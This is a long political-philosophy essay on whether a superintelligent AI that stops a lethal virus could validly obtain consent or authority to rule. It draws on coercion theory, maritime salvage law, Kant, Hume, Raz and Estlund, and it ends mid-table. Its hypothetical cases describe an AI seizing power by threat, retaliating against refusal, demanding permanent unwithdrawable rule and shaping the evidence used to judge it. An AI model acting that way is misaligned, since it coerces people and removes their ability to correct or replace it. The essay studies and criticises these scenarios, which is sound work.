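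A penalty can invalidate consent even if the person imposing it doesn't intend to control anyone. Dougherty imagines a man who honestly warns his victim that he will lose his temper and smash the victim's glasses if he isn't allowed to pinch him. The victim's consent to the pinch is invalid even though the warning is well meant. It would also be invalid if the man gave no warning and the victim knew of his temper only by reputation. So if people voted yes because they knew an AI would retaliate against a refusal, their consent would be invalid even if the AI had never mentioned retaliation.

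Dougherty makes an exception for third parties. A bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully, and given the situation she wants him to do it. Dougherty thinks her consent is valid because she is using the bystander as an extension of her own agency. But if the bully only wants to hear her ask and doesn't care what the bystander does, she doesn't want the bystander to act on her request, and her consent is invalid.

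If the vote alone would satisfy the cult, the AI should therefore decline the office. If the cult will wait to see whether the AI takes power, people could authorize it to rule, but only if that is what they would choose for it to do, given what it cannot control. People who could direct a superintelligence would presumably tell it to catch the cult and leave their parliaments alone. The more the AI could do without ruling, the less sincere their authorization would be. Kiener thinks the condition is too strict, since a rescuer does not have to choose the option that victims like best if it would badly hurt him. That objection might help an AI that would risk its own destruction by fighting the cult, but not one that merely preferred to govern.

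David Owens wrote about promises, which are closer to what a ruler needs because they create duties. In *Duress, deception, and the validity of a promise* (2007), he distinguishes two explanations of why coerced promises are invalid, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. One is that the recipient acted wrongly in getting the promise that way. The other is that he wronged the promisor by doing so. Dougherty describes Owens as defending the second explanation. Owens adds that the wrong must involve the recipient. In a passage that Kiener quotes, he leaves "involvement" deliberately vague, but says that a recipient is not involved unless he caused the duress or knew about it beforehand.

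An AI that knew nothing of the cult's demand could therefore hold people to their promise. An AI that knew of it before the vote might be involved, and one able to monitor every laboratory would almost certainly know. Kiener thinks ignorance should not always protect the recipient. He describes a surgeon who should have noticed that an uncle was forcing a patient to donate a kidney, and who could have excused her by confidentially stating that she was incompatible. Her consent is invalid even though the surgeon did not know. An AI that carelessly failed to notice the cult's demand would be in a similar position.

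Kiener himself thinks third-party coercion invalidates consent only if the recipient of the consent takes part in the coercion, exploits it, or denies the victim a reasonable way out. He applies this test separately to each thing the victim agrees to. If the tattoo artist charges a frightened customer five times the normal price, her consent to the tattoo can be valid even though her consent to the extra charge is not. If the AI needed control of laboratories to stop the virus and also demanded control of schools, people might be bound only by their consent to its control of the laboratories.

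*Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver 2021) gives a related condition, that the recipient must offer every option it has a duty to offer and none it has a duty to withhold. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin 2023) argues that such consent can be partially but not fully valid. Partial validity seems to describe the vote the cult demands fairly well, but it is hard to apply to authority, because a surgeon can respond to weak consent with more caution, whereas a citizen who receives an order has to decide whether to obey it.

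### When the rescuer helped to cause the danger

In case D, the company that sold the cult its software now offers the only remedy, together with its system's rule.

The sociologist Charles Tilly compared states to protection rackets in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). For him, a racketeer produces a danger and then charges people for protection from it. Someone who supplies needed protection but has little control over the danger is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. Tilly thought that governments often operate as rackets, because they protect people from dangers that are imaginary or caused by the governments' own activities. He was explaining how European states grew, not what their subjects owed them. But if he is right about the history, a principle that denies authority to everyone who profits from a danger they helped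 to create would deny it to many existing states as well as the company.

The company is less guilty than a racketeer, since it was reckless rather than predatory. Enoch mentions a similar case, in which a bodyguard isn't working with the attacker but makes little effort to stop him because the threats are good for business. He considers the case borderline and thinks it helps to regard the validity of consent as a matter of degree.

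On Wertheimer's test, whether the consent is valid depends largely on what the company owes people after the sale. Suppose a careless driver runs over a pedestrian and offers to take her to the hospital if she pays him $50. A passing taxi driver could perhaps charge her that much. But the careless driver owes her the ride, so he is proposing that, if she refuses to pay, he will leave her worse off than she has a right to be. If the company similarly owes the world its remedy, any consent it gets by demanding political power in exchange is invalid. Millum thinks that researchers may have some duty to protect a woman whose husband coerced her because of their request for volunteers, even though the request was innocent. The company's duty must be stronger, because its staff had told it not to sell.

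However, in the story the AI's rule is also the means of stopping the virus, because the system cannot work without final authority over laboratories and borders. If a surgeon's careless operation infects a patient's leg, the patient can validly agree to let the surgeon amputate it when that is the only way to save his life, and he can still sue. People might therefore validly accept the powers needed to stop the virus even though the company helped to cause it. But the patient would probably ask for another surgeon, and people could likewise ask why this company should operate the system. If the company could hand the system over to a public body without making it less effective, then the company's control is a condition it sets in return for its help and is not needed to stop the virus.

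The company would also have to tell people about the sale. Voters who thought the company was an innocent rescuer could not know that it owed them the remedy, and might have insisted on a different operator if they had known. If it stayed silent, they could separately complain that it had deceived them.

The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001) sometimes allow a state to plead necessity as an excuse for breaking an obligation, but not if the state contributed to the emergency. According to the Commission's commentary, a contribution rules out the excuse only if it is substantial rather than incidental. Article 25 also requires that the act be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that it not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the state owes the obligation, or of the international community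 as a whole.

Who made a threat can be difficult to judge. Argentina pleaded necessity when foreign investors sued over its emergency measures after its economic collapse of 2001. One arbitration tribunal rejected the plea in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), partly because it found that Argentina's policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. The next year, in *LG&E v. Argentina*, another tribunal accepted the plea for part of the same crisis and found no proof that Argentina had contributed to it.

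Article 25 applies to states and concerns excuses, so it does not determine whether the vote in case D is valid. By analogy, it would prevent the company from citing the virus as an excuse for taking over laboratories without a vote. The company could still stop the virus and then answer for any rights it had violated, instead of claiming that the emergency had removed them.

### Developers who warn of the danger they are building

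Real AI developers have sold nothing to a cult, but several have described their own product as a possible cause of catastrophe. An article in New Humanist from winter 2025 reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. In 2015 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, though he has since sounded more optimistic. Elon Musk warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and later said that his own company could be trusted to develop superintelligence. The article describes a trend among such leaders of trusting their own system to save humanity while being certain that their rivals' systems would destroy it. (Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks extinction by AI is less likely than an asteroid strike. If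 he is right, there is no emergency to justify anyone's rule.)

If one of these companies later offered its AI as the only protection from an AI race, it could not say that the danger had surprised it. But its warnings would also count partly in its favor, because they gave governments a chance to stop it. The company in case D gave governments no such chance when it made its sale.

Developers can reasonably reply that others would build the technology anyway. Altman wrote in a 2015 email to Musk, later published in their litigation, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic has described its work as a calculated bet, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

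To continue the invented example, suppose the risk would have been 22 per cent without a particular company and is 20 per cent because that company joined the race and makes safer systems. Lowering the risk by 2 percentage points could be a good reason to join, but the claim is hard to check. Joining may also push rivals to move faster, which would make the technology more likely to arrive "anyway".

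Even if the claim is true, the company is not an innocent bystander. If five companies each keep racing because the other four would continue without them, each can say that it makes little difference, although together they have raised the risk by 18 points. Similarly, if two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither is excused by the other's shot. The five companies would be jointly responsible for the 18 points unless they had no reasonable way to stop together, for example because governments refused to enforce a halt.

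The reply also defends only the decision to build the system. A company in case D might prove that the cult would have bought similar software elsewhere. This could reduce its blame for the virus, but it would not explain why people should give the company power in return for the remedy.

### Whether an AI inherits its makers' wrong

The AI in case D did not sell the software and may not have existed at the time. If it only carries out the company's instructions, this hardly matters, because the company would be ruling through it. Enoch holds that a victim can demand from anyone working with an attacker whatever he is entitled to demand from the attacker. People could therefore demand from the company's AI what they could demand from the company.

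An AI could be blameless and still be unable to get valid consent. Dougherty describes a man whom a mafioso will kill unless he sincerely threatens to smash a club's windows. The man is justified in making the threat, but the club owner's consent is still invalid because the owner has a right that the man not smash his windows. If the company had forced its AI to withhold the remedy until people accepted the AI's rule, the AI's innocence would not make their acceptance valid.

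The case is harder if the AI breaks away from the company and makes its own proposal. People do not inherit their parents' guilt, but an heir receives an estate only after its debts are paid. If the AI is the company's property, its help may be part of what the company owes, and whoever controls it should provide that help without demanding power. If the AI is a person with rights, nobody can hand it over to settle someone else's debt. It would then be closer to the innocent rescuer in case C, although it might still have to help if helping were easy.

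An AI that came out of the race may also be part of the danger. Suppose that 5 of the 20 points of extinction risk in the invented example come from the possibility that this AI will turn on people if they refuse its rule. If it honestly warned people about that risk and asked for power to make itself safer, it would be like the man who warns that he may smash someone's glasses. The other 15 points might support an offer from an innocent rescuer, but the AI owes people protection from its own violence whether or not they let it rule.

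## The view that it depends on the terms of the rescue

An AI that had no part in making the virus could still demand an enormous amount of power in return for stopping it. In case C it might ask for authority over laboratories until the danger passes, or for authority over everything forever. Voters who expected to die otherwise would probably agree to either. Asking who made the threat does little to distinguish the two requests, although Kiener's point about the tattoo artist who overcharges a frightened customer suggests that they differ. Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries in cases about ships in distress.

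### What a rescuer at sea may charge

In 1903 an English court decided *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*. Two ships sheltering from a gale had come dangerously close, and the captain of one asked a tug for help. The tug's captain answered "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain agreed, but the court refused to enforce the agreement and allowed the tug £200. The tug's crew had not caused the gale, and the ship's captain had known what he was agreeing to.

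An earlier American case, the US Supreme Court's *Post et al. v. Jones et al* (1856), shows how little a desperate party may accept. The whaling ship Richmond ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait in August 1849 with a nearly full cargo of oil. Winter was less than three weeks off, and the nearest port with regular trade was in Hawaii, 5,000 miles away. Three other whalers with room in their holds soon arrived. The Richmond's captain asked the first ship to take his crew and offered it the oil. The captain of another said he would take some of the crew, and some of the oil if it was sold at auction. At the auction the next day, one captain bid a dollar a barrel and the others 75 cents, and the ship sold for five dollars. Two of the whalers each took seven or eight hundred barrels and a large quantity of whalebone, so even at the higher price neither owed more than about $800 for its oil.

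The Richmond's owners sued when the cargo reached New York. The buyers argued that the sale had been better for everyone than a total loss. Justice Robert Grier replied that this argument would justify every sale to a rescuer. He held the sale invalid because "one party had absolute power, and the other no choice but submission". He did not accuse the buyers of bad faith. The Court let them keep half of what they had saved as a reward, plus a fee for carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York. The buyers complained that they had given up the chance to catch whales themselves. Grier thought this chance was poor so late in the season, and that a generous reward made up for it.

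A defender of the AI might argue that any government is better than extinction. Grier's reply applies here too. If being better than extinction were enough to make an agreement binding, people would be bound even by an agreement to become slaves.

Under the modern rule, Article 7 of the Centre for International Law's *1989 International Convention on Salvage*, a court may annul or modify a contract if someone entered it "under undue influence or the influence of danger" and its terms are inequitable. It may also correct a payment that is far too large or too small for the services. Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* that a court can intervene even if the rescuer did not cause the danger, exploit it or even know about it. But danger alone is not enough to undo the contract. In *The Rialto* (1891), an English judge said that people who need rescuing usually bargain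 on unequal terms, and that a court will refuse to uphold their agreement if the price is also exorbitant.

An American court put more weight on the threat to leave. In *Spreckels v. The Jessomene* (1891), a tug's owners claimed $12,000 and said that the ship had nearly been wrecked on the rocks. The court answered that, if so, the captain had agreed under compulsion, since the tug had threatened to abandon him. The danger cited to justify the price also showed that he had not been free to refuse it. An AI that justified its demand for power by saying humanity was close to extinction would face the same difficulty.

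Salvage law is meant to encourage rescue. Under the 1910 convention, someone who towed a leaking tanker away from the coast but then lost the ship earned nothing, so there was little reason to try, according to IMO's *International Convention on Salvage*. Under the 1989 Convention, in force since 1996, such a rescuer can recover expenses and sometimes receive more. In ordinary cases, courts set the reward by considering the danger, the rescuer's skill, costs and risks, and the value of the property saved. The reward cannot exceed that value.

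This limit would hardly restrain an AI that had saved everything people own. But the law does not base payment for a rescue on the value of the lives saved. In *The Medina* (1876), which Lennox-King discusses, a ship with 550 passengers ran aground in the Red Sea. The only ship nearby demanded £4,000 to take them to their destination, and the court allowed £1,800. Under the 1989 Convention, a captain must help anyone in danger of being lost at sea if he can do so without serious danger to his own ship and the people aboard. The people he saves owe him no payment, though national law may provide otherwise. By analogy, an AI that could save billions of people at little risk to itself would have to do so, and could not demand their obedience in return.

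Lennox-King objects that this system is too lenient toward rescuers who behave badly but charge a fair price. If the captain in the Red Sea had asked for £2,000, the agreement would probably have stood, even though he was threatening to abandon the passengers. A court applying the ordinary contract law of duress might have canceled it. She would treat unfair terms as strong evidence against an agreement, but not as a requirement for canceling it. She concedes that a court that canceled a fairly priced agreement might have to award almost the same sum. An AI that refused to help until it won a vote, but asked only for modest powers, would have treated people badly. Canceling its mandate might still do them little good if they needed to give it the same powers anyway.

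### Whether a desperate choice is voluntary

Judges in salvage cases can often avoid deciding whether the captain's consent was valid, because the duty to pay a rescuer does not depend on it. Lennox-King describes a French steamer whose captain hired two tugs and turned away a third. The third tug helped anyway, and the court gave it a moderate reward because a prudent captain would have accepted. It is much harder to see how someone could acquire a right to rule by helping people who had turned him away.

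Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. She imagines Daisy, who lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Daisy wants to leave and is free to, but she would die in the desert. She therefore does not stay voluntarily, even though nobody has threatened her or violated her rights. Nozick, by contrast, thought that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone who narrowed his options acted within their rights.

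On Olsaretti's view, most of the yes votes in case C are not voluntary, even if the AI is innocent. A few may be voluntary. Someone who had always wanted to live under a superintelligence would have voted for it without the virus, so the lack of an alternative is not his reason for voting yes.

The patient with the gangrenous leg is a problem for this view. He agrees to the amputation only because he would otherwise die, so his choice is not voluntary. If consent has to be voluntary to be valid, the surgeon assaults him, and doctors are least able to get valid consent from the patients who most need surgery. Hardly anyone believes either conclusion. The patient's agreement also clearly matters, since the surgeon may not operate if he refuses.

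Olsaretti's account leaves room for a reply, because it defines voluntary choice, not valid consent. Her main target is the libertarian argument that market outcomes are just because people voluntarily agreed to them. Someone who had no acceptable alternative may have good reason to complain about the terms of a deal even though he agreed to them. He could still be allowed to authorize an operation for his own benefit, because ignoring his decision would leave him with even less control over his body. But if the surgeon demanded his house as payment, his agreement would not show that the fee was fair.

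The reply deals with the surgery case, but it weakens the view as a test of consent, since it means that some choices are valid even though they are not voluntary. If Hume is right that the wounded man owes his surgeon a reasonable fee, such choices can create duties as well as permissions. The AI in case C could therefore receive valid consent to something, but it could not defend its terms just by pointing to the vote. It would have to show that they were fair.

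Alan Wertheimer, whose test for duress relies on a moral baseline, reaches a similar result by a different argument in *Exploitation* (1996). He thinks a deal can be exploitative even if it benefits both sides and both validly consent to it. The captain who promises £1,000 to save his ship may be much better off than if no tug had come, but the price makes the deal exploitative. Wertheimer suggests comparing that price with what the tug could have charged in a competitive market. If five tugs had been nearby, none could have held out for £1,000.

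He also raises a puzzle about condemning such deals. A tug that sails past leaves the ship worse off than one that charges too much, so it seems odd to blame only the tug that helped. When lives are at stake, the captain who sails past can be blamed too, because he has broken a legal duty. The puzzle is harder when only property is in danger and nobody has a duty to save it. In practice, courts lower the price instead of forbidding the rescue. Stopping a lethal virus saves lives, so an AI that could easily do it could not defend its price by saying that it might have done nothing.

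### Which powers a rescue could justify

A tug rescuing a ship has to control it for a while. Under Article 8 of the Convention, the captain and the owner must cooperate fully with the rescuers, and once the ship is safe, the owner must take it back when the rescuers reasonably ask. The rescuers earn a reward, but not lasting command of the ship. Similarly, an AI may need a good deal of power to stop a virus. That power is part of the rescue, and any power beyond it is payment.

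One possible mandate lets the system inspect laboratories and DNA orders, ground flights during an outbreak, and direct a police unit that seizes dangerous samples. The mandate expires after two years unless an assembly of governments renews it. The assembly can withdraw it earlier, and engineers who don't answer to the system can shut the system down. Another possible mandate gives the system final authority over everything governments do, with no expiry date and no way to withdraw it.

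The rescue could justify nearly all of the first mandate, but very little of what the second adds. Stopping the virus doesn't require control of schools, pensions or divorce law. The arrangement in the original story falls between the two, since it covers only certain matters but nobody can remove the system. Even those powers may be wider than necessary. The system may need to take down instructions for making the virus, but not criticism of itself. It may also need to overrule a government that is protecting a secret laboratory, without needing to command that government's army in a fishing dispute.

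Wertheimer's comparison with a competitive market gives another way to test the terms. Suppose ten equally capable and trustworthy systems could each stop the virus. Voters would choose the one that asked for the least power, and the others would have to lower their demands. They would probably end up asking for the powers the work required, plus the cost of their chips and electricity. A system that demanded permanent rule over everything could get it only if voters had no alternative. This test assumes that the ten systems would not collude. It also can't determine how much power the work requires, which voters might have to learn from the systems.

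If frightened voters had approved the second mandate, their agreement might still bind them in part, as Kiener's test also implies, since a court can modify a salvage contract instead of annulling it. A judge can order a shipowner to pay £200 instead of £1,000, but people under the AI might have to work out for themselves which of its orders they had a duty to obey, and they would often disagree.

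The terms could also reflect the company's reckless sale in case D. Under Article 18 of the Convention, rescuers may lose some or all of their payment to the extent that their own fault made the rescue necessary. By analogy, people could accept the company's help in stopping the virus and give it little or nothing in return.

### A danger that might never end

Salvage ends when the ship reaches a safe place. People will not forget how to make the virus, so the danger could last as long as civilization does. A defender of permanent rule could say that a two-year mandate is like a tow that ends halfway to port, because people would still be in danger when it expired.

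But a permanent danger means only that people will always need protection, not that they must always get it from the same system or on the same terms. A city will always need a fire department, but it can dismiss the fire chief. Laboratory inspections could continue forever while people replace the system that conducts them, or narrow its powers when better vaccines make some of those powers unnecessary.

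The defender might answer that the right to withdraw is dangerous, because a cult could release its virus while governments were arguing about a replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments review the mandate every five years and each review carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a lapse that ends in catastrophe. Suppose also that a mandate nobody can withdraw has a 5 per cent chance of ending in something equally bad, such as permanent tyranny. The total risk from the reviews reaches about 4.9 per cent after 50 reviews, or 250 years, and over a longer period the permanent mandate looks safer.

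It still isn't sensible to grant permanence now. People could start with a mandate they can withdraw, watch the system for thirty years, and make the mandate permanent if the evidence supports that. If they start with a permanent mandate and it goes badly, they can't change their minds. Waiting would be the wrong choice only if even the first few reviews were very dangerous. If each carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, permanence might be part of what the rescue required, and someone who judges consent by its terms would have to allow it. Rousseau would still object to the submission. Voters should also be suspicious of the claim that reviews are so dangerous, because their evidence for it might come mostly from the system that would gain from permanence.

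### A bargain that no court can rewrite

The Richmond's captain could agree to almost anything on the Arctic coast, because the ship's owners could ask a judge to set the sale aside once the cargo reached New York. The voters have no such protection, because a superintelligence that can defeat armies can ignore a judge. It may therefore seem pointless to ask whether a court would have found its terms fair.

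The lack of a court doesn't make the terms fair, though. The 1849 auction was already unfair years before Grier considered it. If the whalers had sailed to a country with no courts, they would have kept the oil but had no better right to it. Likewise, an AI has no better right to rule because nobody can take it to court.

The terms people can reasonably accept at the start depend on whether they can correct them afterwards. Granting broad powers in an emergency may be sensible if someone can cut them back in six months, but it is much harder to justify if nobody can. A clause that prevents withdrawal is therefore worse than most other bad clauses, because it also makes the others permanent.

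Salvors and shipowners avoid haggling during a storm by using a standard contract. Most salvage now takes place under Lloyd's Open Form, which leaves the price to arbitrators in London, who set it after the rescue, when nobody is in danger. Lennox-King notes that the committee that developed the form included shipowners, salvors, insurers' representatives and maritime lawyers. Governments could draft a mandate for an emergency AI in the same way, before there is an emergency. The mandate could set the AI's powers and an expiry date, and name the body that would review any additions.

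That body would need real power over the system. It might control the chips and electricity the system runs on, or have help from independent AI systems that are about as capable. These checks would have to exist before the handover and survive it. An AI that insisted on final authority over everything would be asking people to give up these checks. Under Article 8, a salvor has to accept help from other salvors when the owner or captain reasonably asks for it, and people could reasonably ask the same of an AI.

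If the virus came before anyone had built such checks, people might still be wise to accept the second mandate. But if terms bind people only when the terms are fair, they would owe the AI only their cooperation in stopping the virus.

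## The view that such rule would not need consent

Most people think they ought to pay taxes to the state they live in, though few have ever agreed to obey it. If a state can have authority without consent, perhaps a superintelligence could too, and it would matter much less whether fear, force or unfair terms had invalidated the vote. Hobbes's claim that an irresistible ruler needs no covenant suggests that it could, although the right he describes may not give anyone a duty to obey. Immanuel Kant, David Hume and, more recently, Christopher Heath Wellman and Joseph Raz offer arguments that might also explain such a duty.

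### Kant: neighbors who cannot avoid one another

Suppose two farmers honestly disagree about who owns a stream. If the stronger one fences it off, the weaker one has to live by his neighbor's opinion, even if that opinion is right. Kant thought the solution was a common law with a judge to apply it, and that either farmer had the right to make the other accept this arrangement.

Kant begins with a right to freedom that everyone has from birth. Guyer (2024) explains in *The Moral Foundation of Right* that people live on a finite surface and cannot avoid dealing with one another, so each may pursue their own ends only as far as everyone else can do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, people have a duty to protect this freedom by entering a civil condition, or life under shared public law. Jukić points out that this duty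 is legal and therefore, unlike an ethical duty, enforceable. Nobody may stay outside the civil condition just because they prefer to.

A virus can spread from one country to all the others. In case C, where the AI and its makers had no part in the danger, a country that refuses laboratory inspections is therefore deciding for the whole world how much risk is acceptable. A Kantian could say that other countries may require it to join a common system of inspection, whether or not its citizens vote for one.

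Putting a superintelligence in charge of that system requires a further argument. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, stress that Kant wanted a legal order with a defined constitutional form. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein (2009) describes branches of government that are each coordinate with the others and subordinate to them. A superintelligence that made the rules, enforced them and settled every dispute about them would not fit this description. Kant, in *The Science of Right*, describes public right as a system of laws that require public announcement, so a superintelligence that grounded flights by secret order would not fit either. Kant also preferred a league of states to a single world state, which he thought likely to become despotic.

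If the AI can act rightly or wrongly, the argument applies to it as well. In lectures that Ripstein quotes, Kant tells people to stop seeking right by their own judgment and leave it to a legislator and a judge. An AI that shared the planet with people would sometimes disagree with them, perhaps about how much electricity it could use. It would then be in the same position as the farmers, and it could not settle the dispute fairly by appointing itself judge.

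### Hume: obedience because society needs it

Hume uses the sleeping passenger to attack consent, but he also has his own explanation of why people should obey. He compares two duties that no instinct supports. People ought to keep their promises because trade and cooperation would collapse if they didn't, and they ought to obey magistrates because society could not survive without them. Since both duties rest on what society needs, Hume thinks "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other".

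If a promise to obey the superintelligence binds people only because society needs them to keep promises, and society also needs them to obey the superintelligence, then they are bound to obey it even without the promise. This is a good argument against treating the vote as indispensable.

Hume thought the first governments needed consent because people are so nearly equal in strength, and even in mental ability before education, that nobody could have ruled many others without their agreement. That reason would not apply to a superintelligence that commanded enough machines.

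Hume's argument works only if society could not survive unless people obeyed the system. That might be true in case C while the virus was spreading. But Hume admits that the need for government is much clearer than the question of whom to obey, which he calls "often the most difficult of any". He gives considerable weight to whoever already holds power, because revolutions cause so much disorder. On the day of the vote, the government of Brazil holds power rather than the AI.

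Thirty years later, the same argument would support the AI's rule, even in case A, where the AI took power by threatening to release the virus. Hume thinks that most lawful governments began in violence. On this argument, any ruler that made itself dangerous to remove would have a claim to obedience, and a superintelligence could presumably make itself dangerous to remove faster than any king could.

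### Wellman: a fair share of a rescue

Wellman, in *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, takes the lack of consent more seriously than Hume does. He starts from a bumper sticker he saw as a child, "Taxation is slavery!", and finds the comparison surprisingly hard to refute. States, like slave owners, coerce people who have not consented. Pointing to the benefits states provide doesn't refute the comparison, because slave owners feed and house their slaves, and an investment company may not take over someone's savings just because it would manage them well. The comparison would still hold if everyone were happy with the arrangement, since slavery would be wrong even if the slaves were happy.

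His defense of the state depends on three claims: that states supply vital benefits, that people could not get them without a state, and that states can supply them without imposing unreasonable burdens. He argues for the second claim by imagining what would happen if the state disappeared. Jane punishes Jennifer for a crime, Jennifer's family thinks the punishment was too harsh and retaliates, and Jane's family sees the retaliation as a new crime. Even decent people would end up feuding, because nobody could settle the dispute for both sides.

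The benefits that justify coercing someone are the ones that other people receive. If a child is drowning, a passerby may take a stranger's rowing boat without asking, and the owner can't object that he gained nothing from it. But the passerby has no right to give the owner orders. In the next chapter of Wellman and Simmons (2005), *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, Wellman accepts that permission to coerce does not by itself create a duty to obey. He bases that duty on fairness, arguing that rescuing everyone from anarchy is a shared chore and that obeying the law is each person's fair share of it.

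A superintelligence would have trouble establishing the second and third claims. Wellman compares the state with having no state, but the voters in the story already have governments. The AI's rule should therefore be compared with those governments advised by the AI, or with those governments under an inspection treaty that the AI helps to run. The AI's rule would also require people to give up self-government permanently, which is not a modest sacrifice like letting inspectors into a laboratory.

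The idea of a fair share also works less well for a very capable ruler. A human government can't control a disease unless most people cooperate. If a superintelligence could find and destroy every sample of the virus while people slept, they would have no chore to share. It might be permitted to act, like the passerby who takes the boat, but this argument would give nobody a duty to obey it. So Wellman's case for authority is strongest for an AI that still needs people's help.

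John Simmons, who wrote the other half of the book, argues that this and every other attempt to explain a duty to obey the law fails. If he is right, neither a superintelligence nor an existing state such as France would have authority over people who had not consented to it.

### Raz: acting on reasons people already have

A pilot in Recife has good reason not to carry the virus to another city. Suppose she would judge correctly whether to fly 70 times out of 100, and the superintelligence's orders would be correct 98 times (the numbers are invented). She would then act on her own reasons better by following its orders than by relying on her own judgment. According to Raz, this is how a person comes to be under an authority. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls Raz's theory the most prominent and influential account of legitimate authority.

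The pilot gets the full benefit only if she stops deciding each case for herself. If she overrode the system whenever she disagreed with it, she would be back to 70. Raz therefore thinks that a legitimate order replaces some of the subject's own reasons, instead of being one more reason for her to weigh.

Kirby sets out three conditions. The first, which the pilot's case meets, is that the subject conforms better to her existing reasons by trying to follow the orders than by not trying. The second is that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. An AI might be better than people at choosing their husbands and wives and still have no authority to do it. The third is that the authority must base its orders on an attempt to weigh the subjects' own reasons. If the AI grounded flights to save electricity for its own projects, it would fail this condition even if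 the passengers happened to be better off staying home.

These conditions deal with case A better than Hume does. The first condition counts only the reasons people have apart from the command. If their only reason to obey is that the AI will otherwise kill them, the AI isn't helping them to do anything they already had reason to do. But an AI that seized power by threat might later meet all three conditions if it then protected people from other dangers on the basis of their own interests.

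Raz gives consent a very small role. He thinks it generally cannot justify an authority that fails the three conditions, although in marginal cases the value of people's expressing trust or loyalty may be decisive. Many critics think this leaves something out. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers their objection that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the ruled, perhaps consent or membership in a community. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his first condition does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

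A superintelligence would raise a more practical problem, because the pilot would have to find out that its orders are correct 98 times out of 100. Kirby shows that Raz is inconsistent about whether she needs to know this. In one place, Raz writes that an authority's legitimacy has to be knowable to its subjects, which fits his view that people who follow an authority are still using their own judgment. Elsewhere he seems to allow a government to act on truths about the good life that its citizens reject, which works only if they need not believe that the government is legitimate.

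If Raz keeps the requirement, the AI's authority extends only as far as people can check its record. Rost doubts that they could check much of it. The system's actions would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without them. After ten years without an outbreak, for example, people could not tell whether the system had prevented five outbreaks or none. The system could also anticipate and shape the statistics people used to judge it.

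### Estlund: why knowing best may not be enough

Even if people had the statistics, Estlund would say that being right does not entitle anyone to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he argues for this with the example of religion. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know how people should live. If expertise gave them authority, they would be entitled to rule even people who honestly doubt their expertise. Estlund thinks such doubts can block the claim to rule even when they are mistaken.

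He doesn't give everyone a veto, because objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others, carry no weight. He also thinks the quality of decisions matters. A coin toss would be as fair as an election, since it gives everybody an equal chance of changing the outcome, but nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. In his view, democracy has authority because it does better than chance and no alternative is both more accurate and acceptable to all reasonable points of view.

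*The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), a reply to Estlund in Cato Unbound, objects that "because I know best" seems a much better justification for rule than "because there are more of us", and that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. The first point has some force here. If a superintelligence had correctly predicted every outbreak for thirty years, it might be unreasonable to doubt its knowledge of viruses, but it would still be reasonable to doubt its aims, or its judgment about how much liberty people should give up for a little more safety.

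Estlund's idea of normative consent could also help the AI. He agrees that consent given under a threat of death has no moral effect, and then asks why a refusal should always have one. Suppose a woman's friend has helped her a lot, and she wrongly refuses to help him clean his garage. Estlund thinks she has a duty to follow his directions as if she had agreed. A defender of the AI could say that voting no in case C was wrong because it endangered millions of other people, so the no voters are bound too.

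This would give the AI less than it needed. Estlund says that the friend may not force her to work. He also thinks that if she wrongly refused to lend her car, her friend still could not take it. Taking over someone's laboratory is more like taking the car. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* goes further, arguing that normative consent cannot establish political authority at all. The paper adds that if it could, it would bind people to whichever procedure made the best decisions, which need not be democratic. That might favor a superintelligence, but reasonable people could object to the procedure, which is the difficulty Estlund started with.

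Even if people would be wrong to refuse all protection, they may not be wrong to refuse a particular protector. Estlund points out that a duty to promote a system of local justice does not by itself oblige people to obey their own local authorities. For states, geography largely settles which authority to obey, since the farmers can go to the nearest court. It could not settle this for a system that governed the whole planet, which would have no district. If an American system and a Chinese one could each stop the virus, a duty to leave anarchy would not determine which of them people should obey.

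### Pettit: a kind ruler nobody can check

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to a ruler whose wisdom nobody doubted. For Pettit, a slave whose master never beats him and lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. According to Rost's account of Pettit, a state can coerce people without dominating them only if they share equally in controlling it.

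The usual remedies, such as replacing officials or narrowing an institution's powers, would not close the gap in ability that worries Rost. A parliament might have the legal right to overrule the superintelligence but be unable to do so, or to recognize when it should.

The objection also makes some of the earlier arguments harder to use. Someone who relies on Wellman would have to show that losing this kind of freedom forever is a reasonable sacrifice, and Kant's argument was itself meant to protect people from living at another's discretion. Hume could answer the objection more easily by treating liberty as one of society's interests among others.

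### Testing a limited version

A less powerful system might escape some of these objections. In a framework published in April 2026, Rost tests one that resembles the narrower mandate in the discussion of rescue terms. A single superintelligence has authority only over a specified matter, such as monitoring existential risks. National and local governments keep all other powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and it needs regular reauthorization. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He sets six conditions, drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and rejects any arrangement that fails even one. He first applies each condition to an existing institution, and most of these institutions are unelected.

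| Condition | Existing institution | Finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
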